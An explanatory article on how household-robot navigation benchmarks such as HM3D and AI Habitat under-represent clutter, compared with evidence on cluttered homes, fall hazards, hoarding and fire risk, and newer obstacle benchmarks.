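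The limit is meant to let the robot cross ledges such as stair steps, the example AI Habitat gives. If the robot couldn't cross them, the storeys of a house would be disconnected. The documentation also says that navigable regions can "flow over low lying objects such as curbs". The same rule lets the simulated robot cross a shoe. Few wheeled household robots could climb a 20 cm ledge, and one that tried to drive over a shoe might push it, get stuck or tip.

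If the simulator counts a shoe as floor, it may place the robot's start or goal on top of the shoe, and the shortest path may run over it. A robot that moves over the shoe isn't blocked, and the simulator records no collision. The shoe also leaves the navigable area unchanged and adds only about 0.08 m² of surface, so it raises the example room's clutter score by less than 0.01.

Researchers who lower the step limit also have to change the voxels, because the software rounds the limit down to a multiple of the voxel height. With 20 cm voxels, a limit of 10 cm becomes zero. Thinner voxels avoid this but require more computation. A low limit may also make the stairs impassable, so it suits tests on a single storey better than tests of a whole house.

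The height setting matters most for low robots. A 1.5 m cylinder does not fit under a dining table about 75 cm high, so the navigation mesh leaves out the floor there. A robot vacuum does some of its cleaning under tables and beds, among chair legs and cables. To test it there, a researcher has to recompute the mesh for a shorter robot.

### How thin objects vanish from a scan

A cable or chair leg can disappear from a scan before the simulator computes the navigation mesh. A depth camera measures distance along a grid of rays, so a narrow object may fall between neighbouring rays or receive only a few readings. At the edge of a chair leg, a reading can mix the leg with the wall behind it and give a distance between the two. Reconstruction software often discards such readings as errors.

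The software then combines readings from several tripod positions. An alignment error of 1 cm can flatten a cable into a line on the floor, and it is almost half the width of a 2.5 cm chair leg. The leg can come out broken, too thin or missing, especially if the software then smooths the mesh or removes small detached pieces.

If a scan misses a chair leg, the seat can still prevent a false route because, at about 45 cm above the floor, it leaves too little headroom for the standard 1.5 m cylinder. But if a researcher recomputes the navigation mesh for a robot vacuum, the floor under the seat becomes navigable, and the virtual vacuum can drive through the place where the leg should be. If the scan does capture the leg, the voxels tend to make it wider than it really is, which can make it too easy to avoid.

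The quality check that Ramakrishnan and colleagues applied to the finished scans would not reveal most of these losses. They rendered views in four directions from points spread over the floor, with the virtual camera at 1.5 m, and counted a view as faulty if more than 5% of its pixels were black or had no depth. A lost chair leg usually produces no such pixels, because the view shows the wall behind it. In 560 of HM3D's scenes, fewer than 5% of views were faulty, compared with 175 scenes in Gibson.

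The views were also coarse. Each was 256 pixels wide and covered 90 degrees, so at 2 m one pixel spans about 1.6 cm, more than twice the thickness of the example cable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues did not count missing cables or chair legs, and the extent of this loss in HM3D is unknown.

### Perfect navigation scores in 2021

HM3D's best-known early result came from PointGoal navigation, in which a robot has to reach a given coordinate. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained robots in 800 of the scenes for 1.5 billion steps, 20 times as many as in the original Habitat experiments. The robots received images from a depth or colour camera, and their own position and heading. The team then tested them in buildings they had not seen.

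| Test buildings | Success with depth camera | Success with colour camera |
|---|---|---|
| Gibson | 100% | 100% |
| HM3D | 99% | 98% |
| Matterport3D | 94% | 85% |

Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggested it might be time to retire the Gibson test. Their result is now mainly of historical interest, as the point when the test became too easy to distinguish the best robots. It was also an achievement in generalisation, because robots trained only in HM3D did at least as well in Gibson's buildings as robots trained in Gibson.

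The experiment does not show that clutter in the training scenes helped. In their supplement, Ramakrishnan and colleagues examined how path efficiency varied with four properties of the training data: total navigable area, image realism, scanning faults, and how closely the training routes matched the test routes in length. The scene clutter score was not among the four. Navigable area had by far the strongest correlation with path efficiency (0.82 to 0.97). They cautioned that these correlations provide little evidence of how well a robot would perform in a real building.

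The results also don't show that the robots avoided contact. The two reported measures were success and SPL, the path-efficiency score, and neither penalizes collisions. In one sample episode, a robot with a colour camera collided 153 times when the shortest route was about 8 m, and the episode still counted as a success. In another, a robot with a depth camera collided 15 times when the shortest route was about 26 m and still achieved a nearly perfect SPL of 0.95. These episodes were chosen to illustrate different levels of efficiency, so they don't establish a typical collision rate.

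If a robot can slide along walls, touching them slows it less. AI Habitat provides one function that moves the robot with sliding and another without. If a robot takes a 25 cm step while pressed against a wall at an angle of 30 degrees, it still advances about 22 cm along the wall with sliding, but without sliding it stays in place and has to turn away before it can move forward.

The Habitat tutorial warns that sliding makes training easier and raises scores in simulation, but that the resulting behaviour transfers less well to physical robots. It refers readers to a 2020 paper by Kadian and colleagues, *Are We Making Real Progress in Simulated Environments?*, for details. Ramakrishnan and colleagues don't say whether they turned sliding off, but Habitat enabled it by default, so their robots probably trained with it.

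Sliding matters more in a cluttered home than in a bare corridor, because a robot that scrapes along a wall may only mark the paint, but one that scrapes along a floor lamp at the same angle could knock it over. In the simulator, the robot loses only about 3 cm of progress.

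## What occupied and hoarded homes contain

A count of the things people keep in plain sight, in homes that nobody prepared for a camera, is a more useful measure than HM3D's clutter score. Such counts are rare because they require households that let strangers photograph everything and researchers with the patience to go through the photographs.

### Thirty-two family homes in Los Angeles

One such count comes from Arnold, Graesch and colleagues (2017), in *Life at Home in the Twenty-First Century*. Their team from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), spent a week in each of 32 homes in and around the city between late 2001 and early 2005. Every family owned its home and had two parents in paid work and two or three children, at least one aged 7 to 12. The houses averaged 1,750 square feet (about 163 m²), less than a third of the average floor space Chang and colleagues gave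 for buildings in Matterport3D.

The researchers took nearly 20,000 photographs, covering every room from several angles. Coders then sorted the objects in each room's photographs into categories, such as furniture or toys. They counted the objects in most categories but estimated the number in the most abundant ones, such as books and CDs.

The count included only objects in plain sight on a table, shelf, wall, floor or hanger. It excluded anything in a drawer, box or cupboard, or behind something else. The totals understate what the families owned, but the rule suits a comparison with scanned homes because a scanning camera can't record what is inside a drawer either.

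| Where the team counted | Visible objects |
|---|---|
| Two bedrooms and the living room of one 91 m² house | 2,260 |
| Main rooms of the six homes with the fullest refrigerator doors | 1,448 on average |
| Main rooms of the seven homes with the barest refrigerator doors | 322 on average |
| Home offices, excluding paper | 21 to 2,337 |
| Garages | As few as 50 in tidy ones, typically 300 to 650 in chaotic ones |

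The table includes refrigerator doors because the team suspected that homes with more magnets and school menus on the refrigerator would also be more crowded. The relationship was not statistically significant, so a refrigerator door is not a dependable guide to the rest of a home. The two averages are still evidence of how much ordinary family homes in one city can differ.

The average home had 438 books and magazines in view, 212 music CDs, 139 toys, 90 DVDs and videotapes, and 39 pairs of shoes. Music and films have since moved largely online, and a count today would probably find far fewer discs and more charging cables. The discs matter little for floor safety because people mostly keep them on shelves.

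For a robot, the location of objects matters more than their total number, and the evidence on location is descriptive. Arnold and colleagues report piles of toys on living room floors, and bedrooms, offices and garages so full that families had trouble crossing them. One father said he usually couldn't get to the closet in his children's room. Another family kept dirty laundry in a spare shower stall. The parents' bedroom suites were fairly tidy, so a robot that performed well there could still fail in a child's bedroom in the same house.

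Surface clutter was just as common. Families left keys, phones, chargers, backpacks and lunch boxes on kitchen counters and tables, and some ate dinner at tables still covered with bills and bulky toys. A robot arm clearing the plates would have to reach between objects it should leave alone.

These homes don't represent all homes, because the team deliberately chose busy families with young children. It estimated that each new child increased a household's possessions by 30% during the preschool years. A retired couple or a student in a rented room would probably have fewer toys on the floor. The families also knew that researchers were coming and may have tidied up first, which would make the counts too low, although few households could stay tidier than usual through a week of filming with two cameras.

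### Comparing the homes with HM3D's labels

AI Habitat offers the nearest equivalent for scanned homes. Its annotators marked 142,646 objects in 216 HM3D spaces with 3,100 rooms, an average of 46 per room. A table in the same paper gives about 60 per room, which doesn't match these totals. The spaces were randomly selected from 950 furnished scans, and at least 14 were commercial premises, such as offices and restaurants.

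The HM3D homes have far lower object counts than three rooms with 2,260 objects, or about 750 per room. Much of the difference comes from the rules for counting.

AI Habitat reports that 34,368 of the items marked in HM3D are walls, doors, ceilings and other architectural features, or things the annotators could not identify. Without them, the average falls to about 35 items per room.

The other main difference is how the two teams treated small things. HM3D's annotators marked books and items of clothing individually where the scan was sharp enough, and otherwise as a group. For example, a living room might have a sofa, a table, a lamp, three pictures, 200 books and 30 DVDs, with no clutter on the floor. It contains 236 objects under the UCLA rule, but an annotator who marks the books as one group and the DVDs as another records eight.

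Other scan collections show how much object counts depend on the annotators. AI Habitat reports about 25 marked objects per room in Matterport3D, about 3 in a set of 35 Gibson buildings, and about 114 in Replica, a small collection of high-quality scans. The rooms themselves are unlikely to differ by a factor of 38 in the number of objects they contain. Matterport3D's annotators tended to merge small objects with the furniture beneath them, so objects on a piano were marked as part of the piano.

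The barest Los Angeles homes are a fairer comparison. If their "main rooms" were a living room, dining room, kitchen and office, 322 objects come to about 80 per room, a little more than twice HM3D's 35. Grouped books alone could explain that gap. The fullest homes had about 360 objects per room, ten times HM3D's figure. That gap is harder to explain by labelling, though a few large bookcases would account for much of it. The counts are consistent with HM3D's homes being tidier than the typical Los Angeles family home, but they don't prove it.

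HM3D's labels are also some evidence that its homes were not stripped of personal belongings. "Bag", "toy", "cardboard box" and "clutter" each occur at least 100 times in the 216 spaces. A toy on a shelf gets the same label as a toy in a doorway, so the amount of floor clutter can't be determined from these totals.

### Hazards in older people's homes

An object count treats a book on the stairs the same as a book on a shelf. Research on falls among older people, who include many of the people care robots are meant to help, focuses more on where objects lie.

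Rugs are the best-documented example in this research. Rosen, Mack and Noonan (2013), in *Slipping and tripping*, used records from 66 US hospitals to estimate that emergency departments treated 37,991 people aged 65 or over each year from 2001 to 2008 for falls associated with rugs and carpets. Nearly 73% of these falls (about 27,700 a year) happened at home. Rugs accounted for 46% and carpets for the rest. The paper lists loose rugs and curled carpet edges as recognised hazards.

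A robot can make a tripping hazard worse by catching the edge of a rug with a wheel and leaving a fold behind. The robot may record a successful run, and someone may fall over the fold an hour later.

In *A need to improve the assessment of environmental hazards for falls*, Blanchet and Edwards (2018) reviewed home safety checklists and pointed out that falls on stairs and in bathrooms carry a high risk of injury. Photographers' lists of items for owners to remove before a scan include bathroom mats, so a scanned bathroom may lack one of its most important hazards.

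Injury figures don't show how many homes have a loose rug or a cord across a walkway, and home visits answer that question only partly. *The Effects of Housing on Health and Health Risks*, a small qualitative study of older people's housing in rural Thailand, reports damaged, often uneven floors in 11 houses and loose plastic or carpet over part of the floor in seven. These counts can't be turned into a rate for older people's homes in general. The damaged floors are a hazard unrelated to belongings, so a tidy house can have them too.

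The share of homes with a hazard also depends on the definition. *A population study on factors associated with unintentional falls*, which studied older people in Tehran who had fallen in the previous year, classed a home as unsafe if it had hazards such as "a small amount of clutter", cords or furniture in walkways, or pets underfoot. By that standard, most of the Los Angeles homes would probably be unsafe. A survey that counted only blocked walkways would give a much lower figure for the same homes.

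Even trained assessors may disagree about clutter. *Evaluation of the Home Environment Assessment for the Visually Impaired (HEAVI)*, which tests a home checklist for people with poor eyesight, gives scores of 0.28 for loose cords on the floor, 0.15 for walkways narrowed by obstacles and 0.09 for bedding on the floor. The scores appear to measure agreement between assessments, with 1 as perfect agreement. All three have wide margins of error that include zero. One possible reason for the low scores is that loose objects move between assessments.

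Older people interviewed for *Malaysian older persons’ perceptions about falls and their desired educational website characteristics* mentioned hazards such as mats, poor lighting and cluttered rooms. They also mentioned excited pets and running grandchildren, moving hazards that scans normally leave out.

A hazard on a checklist doesn't necessarily cause many falls. The HOME FAST checklist covers 25 items, including flooring, lighting, storage and stairs, and gives one point for each hazard. *Home Hazards With Fear of Falling* reports an odds ratio of 1.016 between the checklist score and falls. If that figure applies to each point, a home with ten more hazards than another has only about 17% higher odds of a fall (1.016 to the power of 10 is 1.17). This association also can't show that the hazards cause the falls, because a frail person may both fall more often and find it harder to pick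 things up.

Trials that remove hazards from some homes and not others give better evidence of whether hazards cause falls. Their results are most encouraging for people already at high risk of falling, such as those who have fallen before, and much less encouraging for older people in general. The same cord therefore deserves more caution from a household robot in some homes than in others. A safety test that scores only the object would miss this difference.

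### Hoarding and how common it is

Arnold and colleagues write that the accumulations psychologists study in hoarding go far beyond anything in their study's 32 households.

In *Prevalence of hoarding disorder*, Postlethwaite, Kellett and Mataix-Cols (2019) define this psychiatric diagnosis as a persistent difficulty in discarding possessions, which leads to severe clutter, obstructs living areas and causes significant distress and impairment. An untidy home is not enough for the diagnosis, since the person living there may have no difficulty throwing things away.

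Postlethwaite and colleagues combined 11 studies with about 53,000 participants, most of them in Europe, and estimated that 2.5% of working-age adults have hoarding disorder (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 3.6%). Individual estimates ranged from 0.8% to 6%, and chance explains very little of that spread. Most of the samples relied on self-reports. The only study that used the current diagnostic criteria and assessed clutter inside the home found 1.5%.

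Other figures fall towards both ends of this range. *Meta-analysis of genome-wide association studies of hoarding symptoms in 27,651 individuals* gives a prevalence of 1% to 2.5% for hoarding disorder and estimates as high as 9% for hoarding symptoms. In *Hoarding symptoms are associated with higher rates of disability*, 5.7% of 16,312 volunteers in a research registry reported symptoms at a clinical level. The volunteers had a median age in the sixties and may differ from the general population.

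People with hoarding symptoms don't always live in cluttered homes. *Prevalence, Comorbidity and Heritability of Hoarding Symptoms in Adolescence*, a Swedish study of 15-year-old twins, found significant hoarding symptoms in 2% of them when the definition required clutter and 3.7% when it didn't. Teenagers are a special case, since their parents may clear up after them, but the result suggests that counting people who report symptoms can overstate the number of cluttered homes.

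These are also percentages of people, while a robot maker needs percentages of homes. If every home had two adults and each adult independently had a 2.5% chance of having hoarding disorder, about 4.9% of homes would include at least one person with it. The share is lower if many people with the disorder live alone. Either way, a robot sold to 100,000 households would probably end up in a few thousand homes where someone has the disorder, unless its maker screened customers or people with the disorder rarely bought one.

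### The Clutter Image Rating

Clinicians and fire services often rate how cluttered a room is with the Clutter Image Rating, which has nine photographs each of a living room, a kitchen and a bedroom, numbered from 1 (uncluttered) to 9 (extremely cluttered). The assessor picks the photograph most like the real room. The floor and furniture are clear in the lowest-rated photographs. Belongings cover much of both around the middle of the scale, and piles bury the furniture near the top.

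In a freedom of information request to Northamptonshire Fire and Rescue Service, *NFRS FOI 26 38988 Hoarding fires* (2026), a member of the public described level 4 and above as high risk. That was the requester's wording, not the service's, but it gives an idea of how people use the scale.

Many people with the diagnosis live at around that level. *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* gives average ratings for 68 patients of 4.3 for bedrooms, 4.2 for living rooms and 3.8 for kitchens. The standard deviation was about 2, so some rooms were nearly clear and others were close to the top of the scale. The patients were aged 19 to 64, and hoarding symptoms tend to become more severe with age, so the homes of older people with the disorder may be more cluttered.

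The rating is quick and requires no measuring, but this limits its use for robot testing because it does not record how wide the remaining path is or whether the piles are stable. Two living rooms could both match picture 6 even if only one had a clear route to the door.

### A robot 0.5 m wide

Geometry can fill part of this gap. A rectangular robot 0.5 m wide and 0.6 m long needs a little more than 0.5 m of width to drive straight ahead. It needs room for its diagonal, which is √(0.5² + 0.6²), or about 0.78 m, to turn on the spot. A round robot 0.5 m across needs the same width for both.

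| Clear width of the path | Round robot, 0.5 m across | Rectangular robot, 0.5 m by 0.6 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 m | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| 0.6 m | Can pass and turn, with 5 cm to spare on each side | Can pass but cannot turn |
| 0.8 m | Can pass and turn easily | Can turn with 1 cm to spare on each side |
| 0.9 m | Can pass and turn easily | Can turn with 6 cm to spare on each side |

A hallway 0.9 m wide gives either robot enough room. Boxes 30 cm deep along one wall narrow the path to 0.6 m, and the rectangular robot can get in but has to reverse all the way out. If its sensors mostly face forwards, it reverses with a limited view of what is behind it and 5 cm between it and the boxes. Boxes 45 cm deep keep both robots out, although a person could still squeeze past sideways.

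A high clutter rating makes such narrow paths more likely, but testers have to measure the width in each home. If the robot's position estimate can be off by 5 cm, it has no clearance left in the 0.6 m path and may brush against an unstable stack of magazines.

Simulated robots are often narrower than these two. The one in AI Habitat's experiments on finding objects in HM3D was 36 cm wide, so it could pass through the 45 cm gap that is too narrow for both of them.

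The robot also takes up space that the resident needs. In a path 0.6 m wide, a robot of either shape leaves no room for anyone to get by. If its battery runs out there, or it stops because its sensors detect an obstacle on every side, it blocks the path and may be the heaviest object in the way. Stopping is normally the safe response when a robot is unsure what to do, but it may be the wrong response on the only route between a bedroom and the front door.

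### Fires and blocked exits

Postlethwaite and colleagues list fire and obstructed escape routes among the risks of severe hoarding, along with falls, infestation and contaminated food. The City of Albuquerque's *Hoarding and Fire Safety* adds that blocked windows and exits make it harder for firefighters to fight a fire and rescue people.

London Fire Brigade attended 1,028 fires involving hoarding in 2025, up from 954 in 2024, and reports more than 970 injuries in such fires since 2021. Cooking caused 226 of the fires in 2025. Another 137 started because something was too close to a source of heat.

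Numbers for smaller areas are much less stable. Northamptonshire Fire and Rescue Service recorded eight hoarding fires in 2024 and 18 in 2025. The increase could reflect more fires, better recording or chance. The service categorises these fires as "excessive and dangerous storage" based on what firefighters see, not on a diagnosis. England's Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government uses the same category in its national statistics for 2020 to 2025, *Dwelling fires associated with excessive and dangerous storage by cause of fire* (2026).

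Evidence on deaths is weaker. A local news report, Southern Maryland News Net's *Hoarding Conditions and The Increased Dangers and Difficulties It Imposes*, cites a study that linked hoarding to nearly a quarter of preventable deaths in home fires, even though hoarding fires are a small percentage of the total. The report doesn't name the study, so readers can't check where the deaths happened or how the researchers decided which were preventable. The figure is plausible because clutter feeds a fire and slows escape, but it is too uncertain to use in a risk calculation.

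Somerville, NJ, warns in *Hoarding and fire safety* that a heater may tip over into a pile and that the weight of piles can wear out electrical wiring. A robot that nudges a heater, or pushes a bag of newspapers against it, could start a fire without being damaged itself. The robot's charging dock also needs a socket and clear space around it, and both may be scarce in a hoarded room.

In a simulator that records only contact, pushing the bag against the heater would look the same as pushing it against a wall.

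### When tidying does harm

Clearing the floor first can harm someone with hoarding disorder, though people with robot vacuums often do it themselves. People with the disorder feel a need to keep their possessions, whatever their value, and are distressed by discarding them, according to *Meta-analysis of genome-wide association studies of hoarding symptoms in 27,651 individuals*. A robot that puts a pile of old newspapers in the recycling removes a fire hazard but may cause the distress that defines the disorder.

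*Beliefs about possessions associated with Hoarding Disorder*, by Smith, Nathwani and colleagues, describes substantial evidence that these beliefs are important for understanding and treating the disorder. A robot's camera can detect a newspaper but not the resident's reason for keeping it. London Fire Brigade asks families, carers and support workers to help people who hoard reduce their fire risk, and that kind of help includes the resident in the decision.

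A robot can also do harm by moving things without discarding them, even when the resident has no diagnosis of hoarding disorder. A resident may know that the gas bill is in the third pile from the window, and could lose track of it if a robot rearranges the piles. A person with poor eyesight may find a pill box by touch in its usual place, and could miss a dose if a robot puts it in a drawer.

Leaving clutter alone isn't always kind to residents either. An analysis of the Los Angeles families, summarised by Arnold and colleagues, found that mothers who described their homes as messy or cluttered had daily patterns of the stress hormone cortisol that suggested lower mood towards the evening. The fathers were relatively unaffected. Clearing the living room might therefore relieve one person in a house and make no difference to another. The only dependable way for a robot to tell which objects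 it may move is to ask and remember the answer.

A tidying benchmark that awards a point for every object put away would give a robot full marks for emptying a room against its owner's wishes.

### What a static scan can represent

The table uses six common hazards to show the difference between capturing an object's shape and capturing its danger. The harms listed are possible outcomes inferred from how the objects behave, and are not ranked by frequency.

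| Hazard | Possible harm to a person | Possible harm to the home or robot | Can a static scan represent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable on the floor | The robot drags a loop into a walkway and somebody trips | The robot pulls a lamp off a table or winds the cable round an axle | Barely: it may appear as a coloured line, but it cannot snag or pull |
| Small toy | The robot pushes it to a place where somebody steps on it | The toy breaks or jams a wheel | Partly: the scan may capture its shape, but the toy cannot roll, and the simulator may treat it as floor |
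| Spilled liquid | The robot spreads it and somebody slips | The floor stains or the robot's electronics fail | No: it may appear as a stain or a hole in the model, and it is neither wet nor slippery |
| Pet bowl | Somebody slips on the spilled water | Water reaches an extension lead, and the pet has nothing to drink | Partly: the scan may capture the bowl, but it cannot tip or spill |
| Unstable pile | It falls on somebody or traps them in a room | It buries the robot or lands against a heater | Partly: the scan captures the visible surface, but the pile can never fall |
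| Blocked exit | A resident cannot get out, or firefighters cannot get in | The robot gets stuck and narrows the route further | Yes, if somebody scans the home in that state |

The blocked exit is probably the most dangerous of the six for a resident during a fire. It is also the one a scan can represent best, because it depends mainly on the size and position of large objects. The usual test setup can still exclude it. Like PointGoal navigation, AI Habitat's object-finding task uses only goals the robot can reach. A bed behind a blocked doorway therefore never becomes a goal from the hallway, and no episode tests whether the robot would report the blockage.

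## Navigation tests that put obstacles back on the route

Robots also hit things in tidy scans, so any test with added obstacles needs a baseline without them. Pham, Luong and Le (2026) provide a recent one in *Successful but Unsafe*. They ran six published navigation systems through 1,839 episodes of the continuous version of Room-to-Room, in unmodified Matterport3D buildings that were new to the systems. Depending on the system, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful episodes included at least one contact.

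A contact here means the simulator cut short a forward step because it would have left the navigation mesh. This covers walls and furniture but not objects low enough to count as floor. The figures come from runs with sliding switched on, which lets robots scrape along whatever they hit. When Pham and colleagues switched it off, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, so much of the success in tidy buildings had depended on sliding.

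A collision in a cluttered home is therefore weak evidence that the clutter caused it. A better test compares runs that differ only in the obstacle. Three benchmarks have added obstacles to navigation tests, and some come closer to this comparison than others.

### Furniture a robot can push

*Interactive Gibson Benchmark (iGibson 0.5)* (Xia, Shen and colleagues, 2019), the oldest of the three, is now mainly of historical interest, but it introduced the question of how much a robot disturbs a home on its way through, which the usual scores don't measure. The team started with 106 Gibson scans. Software picked out the parts of each scan that looked like chairs, desks, doors, sofas or tables, and human annotators matched them to similar computer models. The team then cut out each scanned item, filled the hole and put the model in its place with the original colours. This produced 1,984 movable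 objects.

In every episode, the simulator also placed ten smaller objects at random on the floor, chosen from baskets, shoes, pots and toys that weighed the same as real ones. The objects are realistic clutter, but placing them at random is unrealistic. In an occupied home, shoes tend to collect by the door and toys where children play, so some routes are much more cluttered than others.

Most earlier measures would have counted any push as a collision. Xia and colleagues argued that a robot in a cluttered home sometimes has to push things aside, and they scored the route and the disturbance separately. The score for the route, path efficiency, is the same as SPL, with the shortest path worked out as if there were no movable objects. The score for the disturbance is new:

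effort efficiency = ½ × [m₀l₀ / Σ mᵢlᵢ + TG / (TG + Σ Fₜ)]

m₀ is the robot's mass, l₀ is the distance it travels, and Σ mᵢlᵢ is the sum of mass times distance moved for the robot and each object. G is the robot's weight, T is the number of time steps, and Fₜ is the force the robot applies to its surroundings at step t. A robot that touches nothing has an effort efficiency of 1.

Suppose a 10 kg robot drives 6 m in 300 steps and pushes a 20 kg table 1 m along the way, applying 60 N for 50 steps. The first term of its effort efficiency is 60/80, or 0.75, and the second is about 0.91, so the average is 0.83. On another run, it knocks a 0.5 kg vase 30 cm across the floor with a force of 5 N for five steps. The vase breaks, but the robot's effort efficiency is 0.998.

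The score measures physical work, so it is a poor guide to harm. Moving the table, for example, may have done no damage.

The overall Interactive Navigation Score is a weighted average of the two efficiencies. With equal weights, a robot that wanders without touching anything and never finds the goal still scores 0.5, which is another reason to read the two efficiencies separately.

Xia and colleagues trained two simulated robots, a small TurtleBot and a heavier Fetch, to find out how the two efficiencies trade off. They used reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error from rewards. The robots earned 10 points for reaching the goal and smaller amounts for getting closer, and lost 0, 0.1 or 1 point for touching objects.

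- With no penalty, the robots followed the shortest path and pushed objects out of the way.
- With a penalty of 1, they disturbed the least but took longer routes, and sometimes failed to reach the goal when something blocked the way.
- With a penalty of 0.1, the Fetch robots had almost the same path efficiency as with no penalty and disturbed less.

The small-penalty result is the most useful because it means some of the pushing was unnecessary. The penalty also changed which objects the robots avoided. One set of TurtleBots couldn't move sofas, so they steered round them even without a penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 they also avoided baskets, and with a penalty of 1 they avoided even cups. The heavier Fetch robots could move small tables and sofas, and learned to do so. A stronger robot may therefore need a larger penalty in a home where people are sitting on the furniture.

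The robots performed about as well in two buildings they had not trained in as in the eight training buildings. This was a limited test of generalization, because the new buildings contained the same kinds of movable objects and the robots did not have to find a route. The robots received the next ten points of the shortest path as they drove, so the experiment tested only how they dealt with obstacles along it.

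Later work also scores contact by its quality. *Bench-NPIN* (2025), a benchmark for robots that push objects without grasping them, likewise treats collision counts as insufficient for tasks that require controlled contact. It has separate measures for reaching a place and for delivering boxes.

### Blocked routes in Room-to-Room

A suitcase in a hallway causes a different problem if somebody has told the robot to go straight down it. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Navigating Beyond Instructions* by blocking routes in Room-to-Room, the benchmark in which a robot jumps between camera positions in Matterport3D buildings.

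They built the obstructed version, R2R-UNO, in four steps:

1. They looked for connections on each route that the robot could do without because another way round existed.
2. They removed one, two or three of these connections and left the written directions unchanged.
3. They used an image generator to paint an object into the photographs taken at either end of the missing connection. The choices were a chair, table, sofa, potted plant, basket, piece of exercise equipment, vacuum cleaner, suitcase, toy or dog.
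4. They used a second model to check whether the object was recognisable, and picked from the better pictures.

Almost all the original routes (98.8%) had at least one obstructed version. The average route grew from 6 camera positions to about 8 with one blockage and 11 with three.

Most of the five existing systems succeeded on 60% to 70% of ordinary routes, but the five systems' success rates fell to around 40% when a single connection was blocked. Hong and colleagues then retrained two of the systems in two ways. The simple way mixed obstructed routes into the training data. Their own method, ObVLN, started with clear routes and gradually introduced obstructed ones. For systems that keep a map, it also marked the unreachable position on the map so that the robot could look for another way to reach it. The table gives success rates in buildings the systems had not trained in.

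| System and training | Clear route | One blockage | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET, ordinary training | 72% | 44% | 31% | 23% |
| DUET, simple mixture | 65% | 65% | 63% | 60% |
| DUET, ObVLN | 72% | 67% | 65% | 63% |
| HAMT, ordinary training | 65% | 34% | 22% | 16% |
| HAMT, simple mixture | 64% | 49% | 42% | 35% |
| HAMT, ObVLN | 67% | 51% | 43% | 38% |

With one blockage, DUET lost 28 points and ObVLN recovered 23 of them (82%). HAMT, which keeps no map, lost 31 points and recovered 17 (55%). A map evidently helps a robot that has to turn back and try another route.

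After training on the simple mixture, DUET's success on clear routes dropped by 7 points, and its average path there grew from about 17 m to 25 m, because it had learned to take detours when nothing was in the way. Gradual training avoided most of this. A developer who adds clutter to training scenes should therefore retest the robot in clear ones.

The robots seem to have learned more about searching for a detour than about recognising obstacles. In a separate comparison, Hong and colleagues trained and tested DUET with connections blocked but no objects painted in. The model still succeeded on 60.5% of routes with one blockage, compared with 68.5% with the painted objects and the quality check.

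The experiment has two large gaps as a safety test. The robot still can't touch anything on its way, so there is no collision rate to report. Hong and colleagues chose this setting to study planning without the complications of an obstacle's size and shape, so a dog on the route has the same effect as a sofa.

Every blocked route has a way round, so these episodes, like the standard tasks, don't show whether a robot would report a completely blocked route.

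No independent replication of these results appears to have been published. Pham and colleagues list ObVLN among earlier work on obstacles but did not rerun it. All five systems in the original study declined, which gives some support for the size of the drop. Even the one trained on far more data lost nearly 20 points. The evidence that training recovers most of the loss is weaker because it comes from only two systems and one team.

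### The same route past a baby and a bin

Neither benchmark tests whether a robot treats a baby differently from a bin. Bae, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, designed OSMA-Bench for this. They grouped 18 obstacles into three tiers, based on how bad a collision would be and how likely it is:

- High caution: an adult, a boy, a girl, a baby, a dog and a cat.
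- Moderate caution: wine, water, hot chocolate, a vase, a floor pot and a table lamp.
- Low caution: a bin, a delivery box, a cushion, a cardboard box, a wooden crate and a bag.

The scenes are synthetic kitchens from a simulator called RoboCasa, not scans of real homes. Five kitchen layouts and seven routes, such as from the fridge to the sink, make 35 combinations. For each one, the robot repeats the route with a different obstacle at the same spot each time. The total is 625 runs, excluding five in which the person would have been both the obstacle and the destination.

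The comparison is matched, so if a robot passes 20 cm from both a bin and a baby in the same kitchen, the layout can't explain the lack of extra care around the baby. The match isn't perfect, because an adult takes up more of the passage than a cup does. Bae and colleagues reduced this effect by measuring from the robot's surface to the obstacle's surface, and acknowledged that some of it remains.

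They also excluded two narrow kitchen layouts, where the robot had too little space to vary its distance, and three in which a central island forced the same detour every time. The exclusions make sense for testing what distance a robot chooses, but they mean that the results describe robots with enough space to make that choice, which a hallway lined with boxes doesn't provide.

### Speed divided by distance

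To measure caution, OSMA-Bench divides the robot's speed by its distance from the obstacle whenever the robot is within 1.25 m of it. Speed alone is a poor measure because 0.5 m/s may be reasonable across a room from a child but alarming beside one.

| Speed | Distance from obstacle | Speed divided by distance | Time to contact if heading straight for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1 m | 0.5 per second | 2 seconds |
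| 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m | 2 per second | 0.5 seconds |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.25 m | 1 per second | 1 second |

Halving the speed at 25 cm doubles the time available to react, but the robot still has less time than it had at full speed a metre away.

The benchmark calculates ratios for acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) in the same way. Its seven measures per run are the average and maximum of each of the three ratios, plus the robot's smallest distance from the obstacle.

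The Semantic Sensitivity Index summarises whether these measures follow the expected order of caution. For each kitchen and route, Bae and colleagues average each measure over the obstacles in each tier and compare the tiers in pairs. Suppose a robot stays 30 cm from low-caution obstacles, 45 cm from moderate ones and 60 cm from living ones. All three pairs are in the right order, so the score is 1. If it stays only 40 cm from living obstacles, two pairs are right and one is wrong, so the score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A complete reversal scores −1. The index is the average of these scores over the seven measures and all usable combinations of kitchen and route. A robot that ignores what the obstacle is should score about 0.

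The index depends only on the order of the values, not on how much they differ. A robot that stays 30, 31 and 32 cm from the three tiers gets a perfect score for distance, although the extra 2 cm would do little to protect a crawling baby. An index near 1 would therefore be necessary but not sufficient for good behaviour in this test.

### Results for the two model families

Bae and colleagues tested two families of models. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into robot movements. A vision-language model produces text from images and text, so it needs extra software to drive a robot. The team used two frameworks for this, PIVOT and VoxPoser. With PIVOT, the model picks the next point to drive to from numbered marks on a picture. With VoxPoser, the model writes a short program that sets a distance and speed for each obstacle, and a conventional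 planner works out the path.

| System | Models | Success rate | Successful runs without contact | Semantic Sensitivity Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action | 4 | 28.1% to 69.2% | 40.6% to 57.8% | −0.595 to −0.262 |
| Vision-language with PIVOT | 8 | 47.8% to 96.2% | 77.8% to 89.5% | −0.140 to 0.132 |
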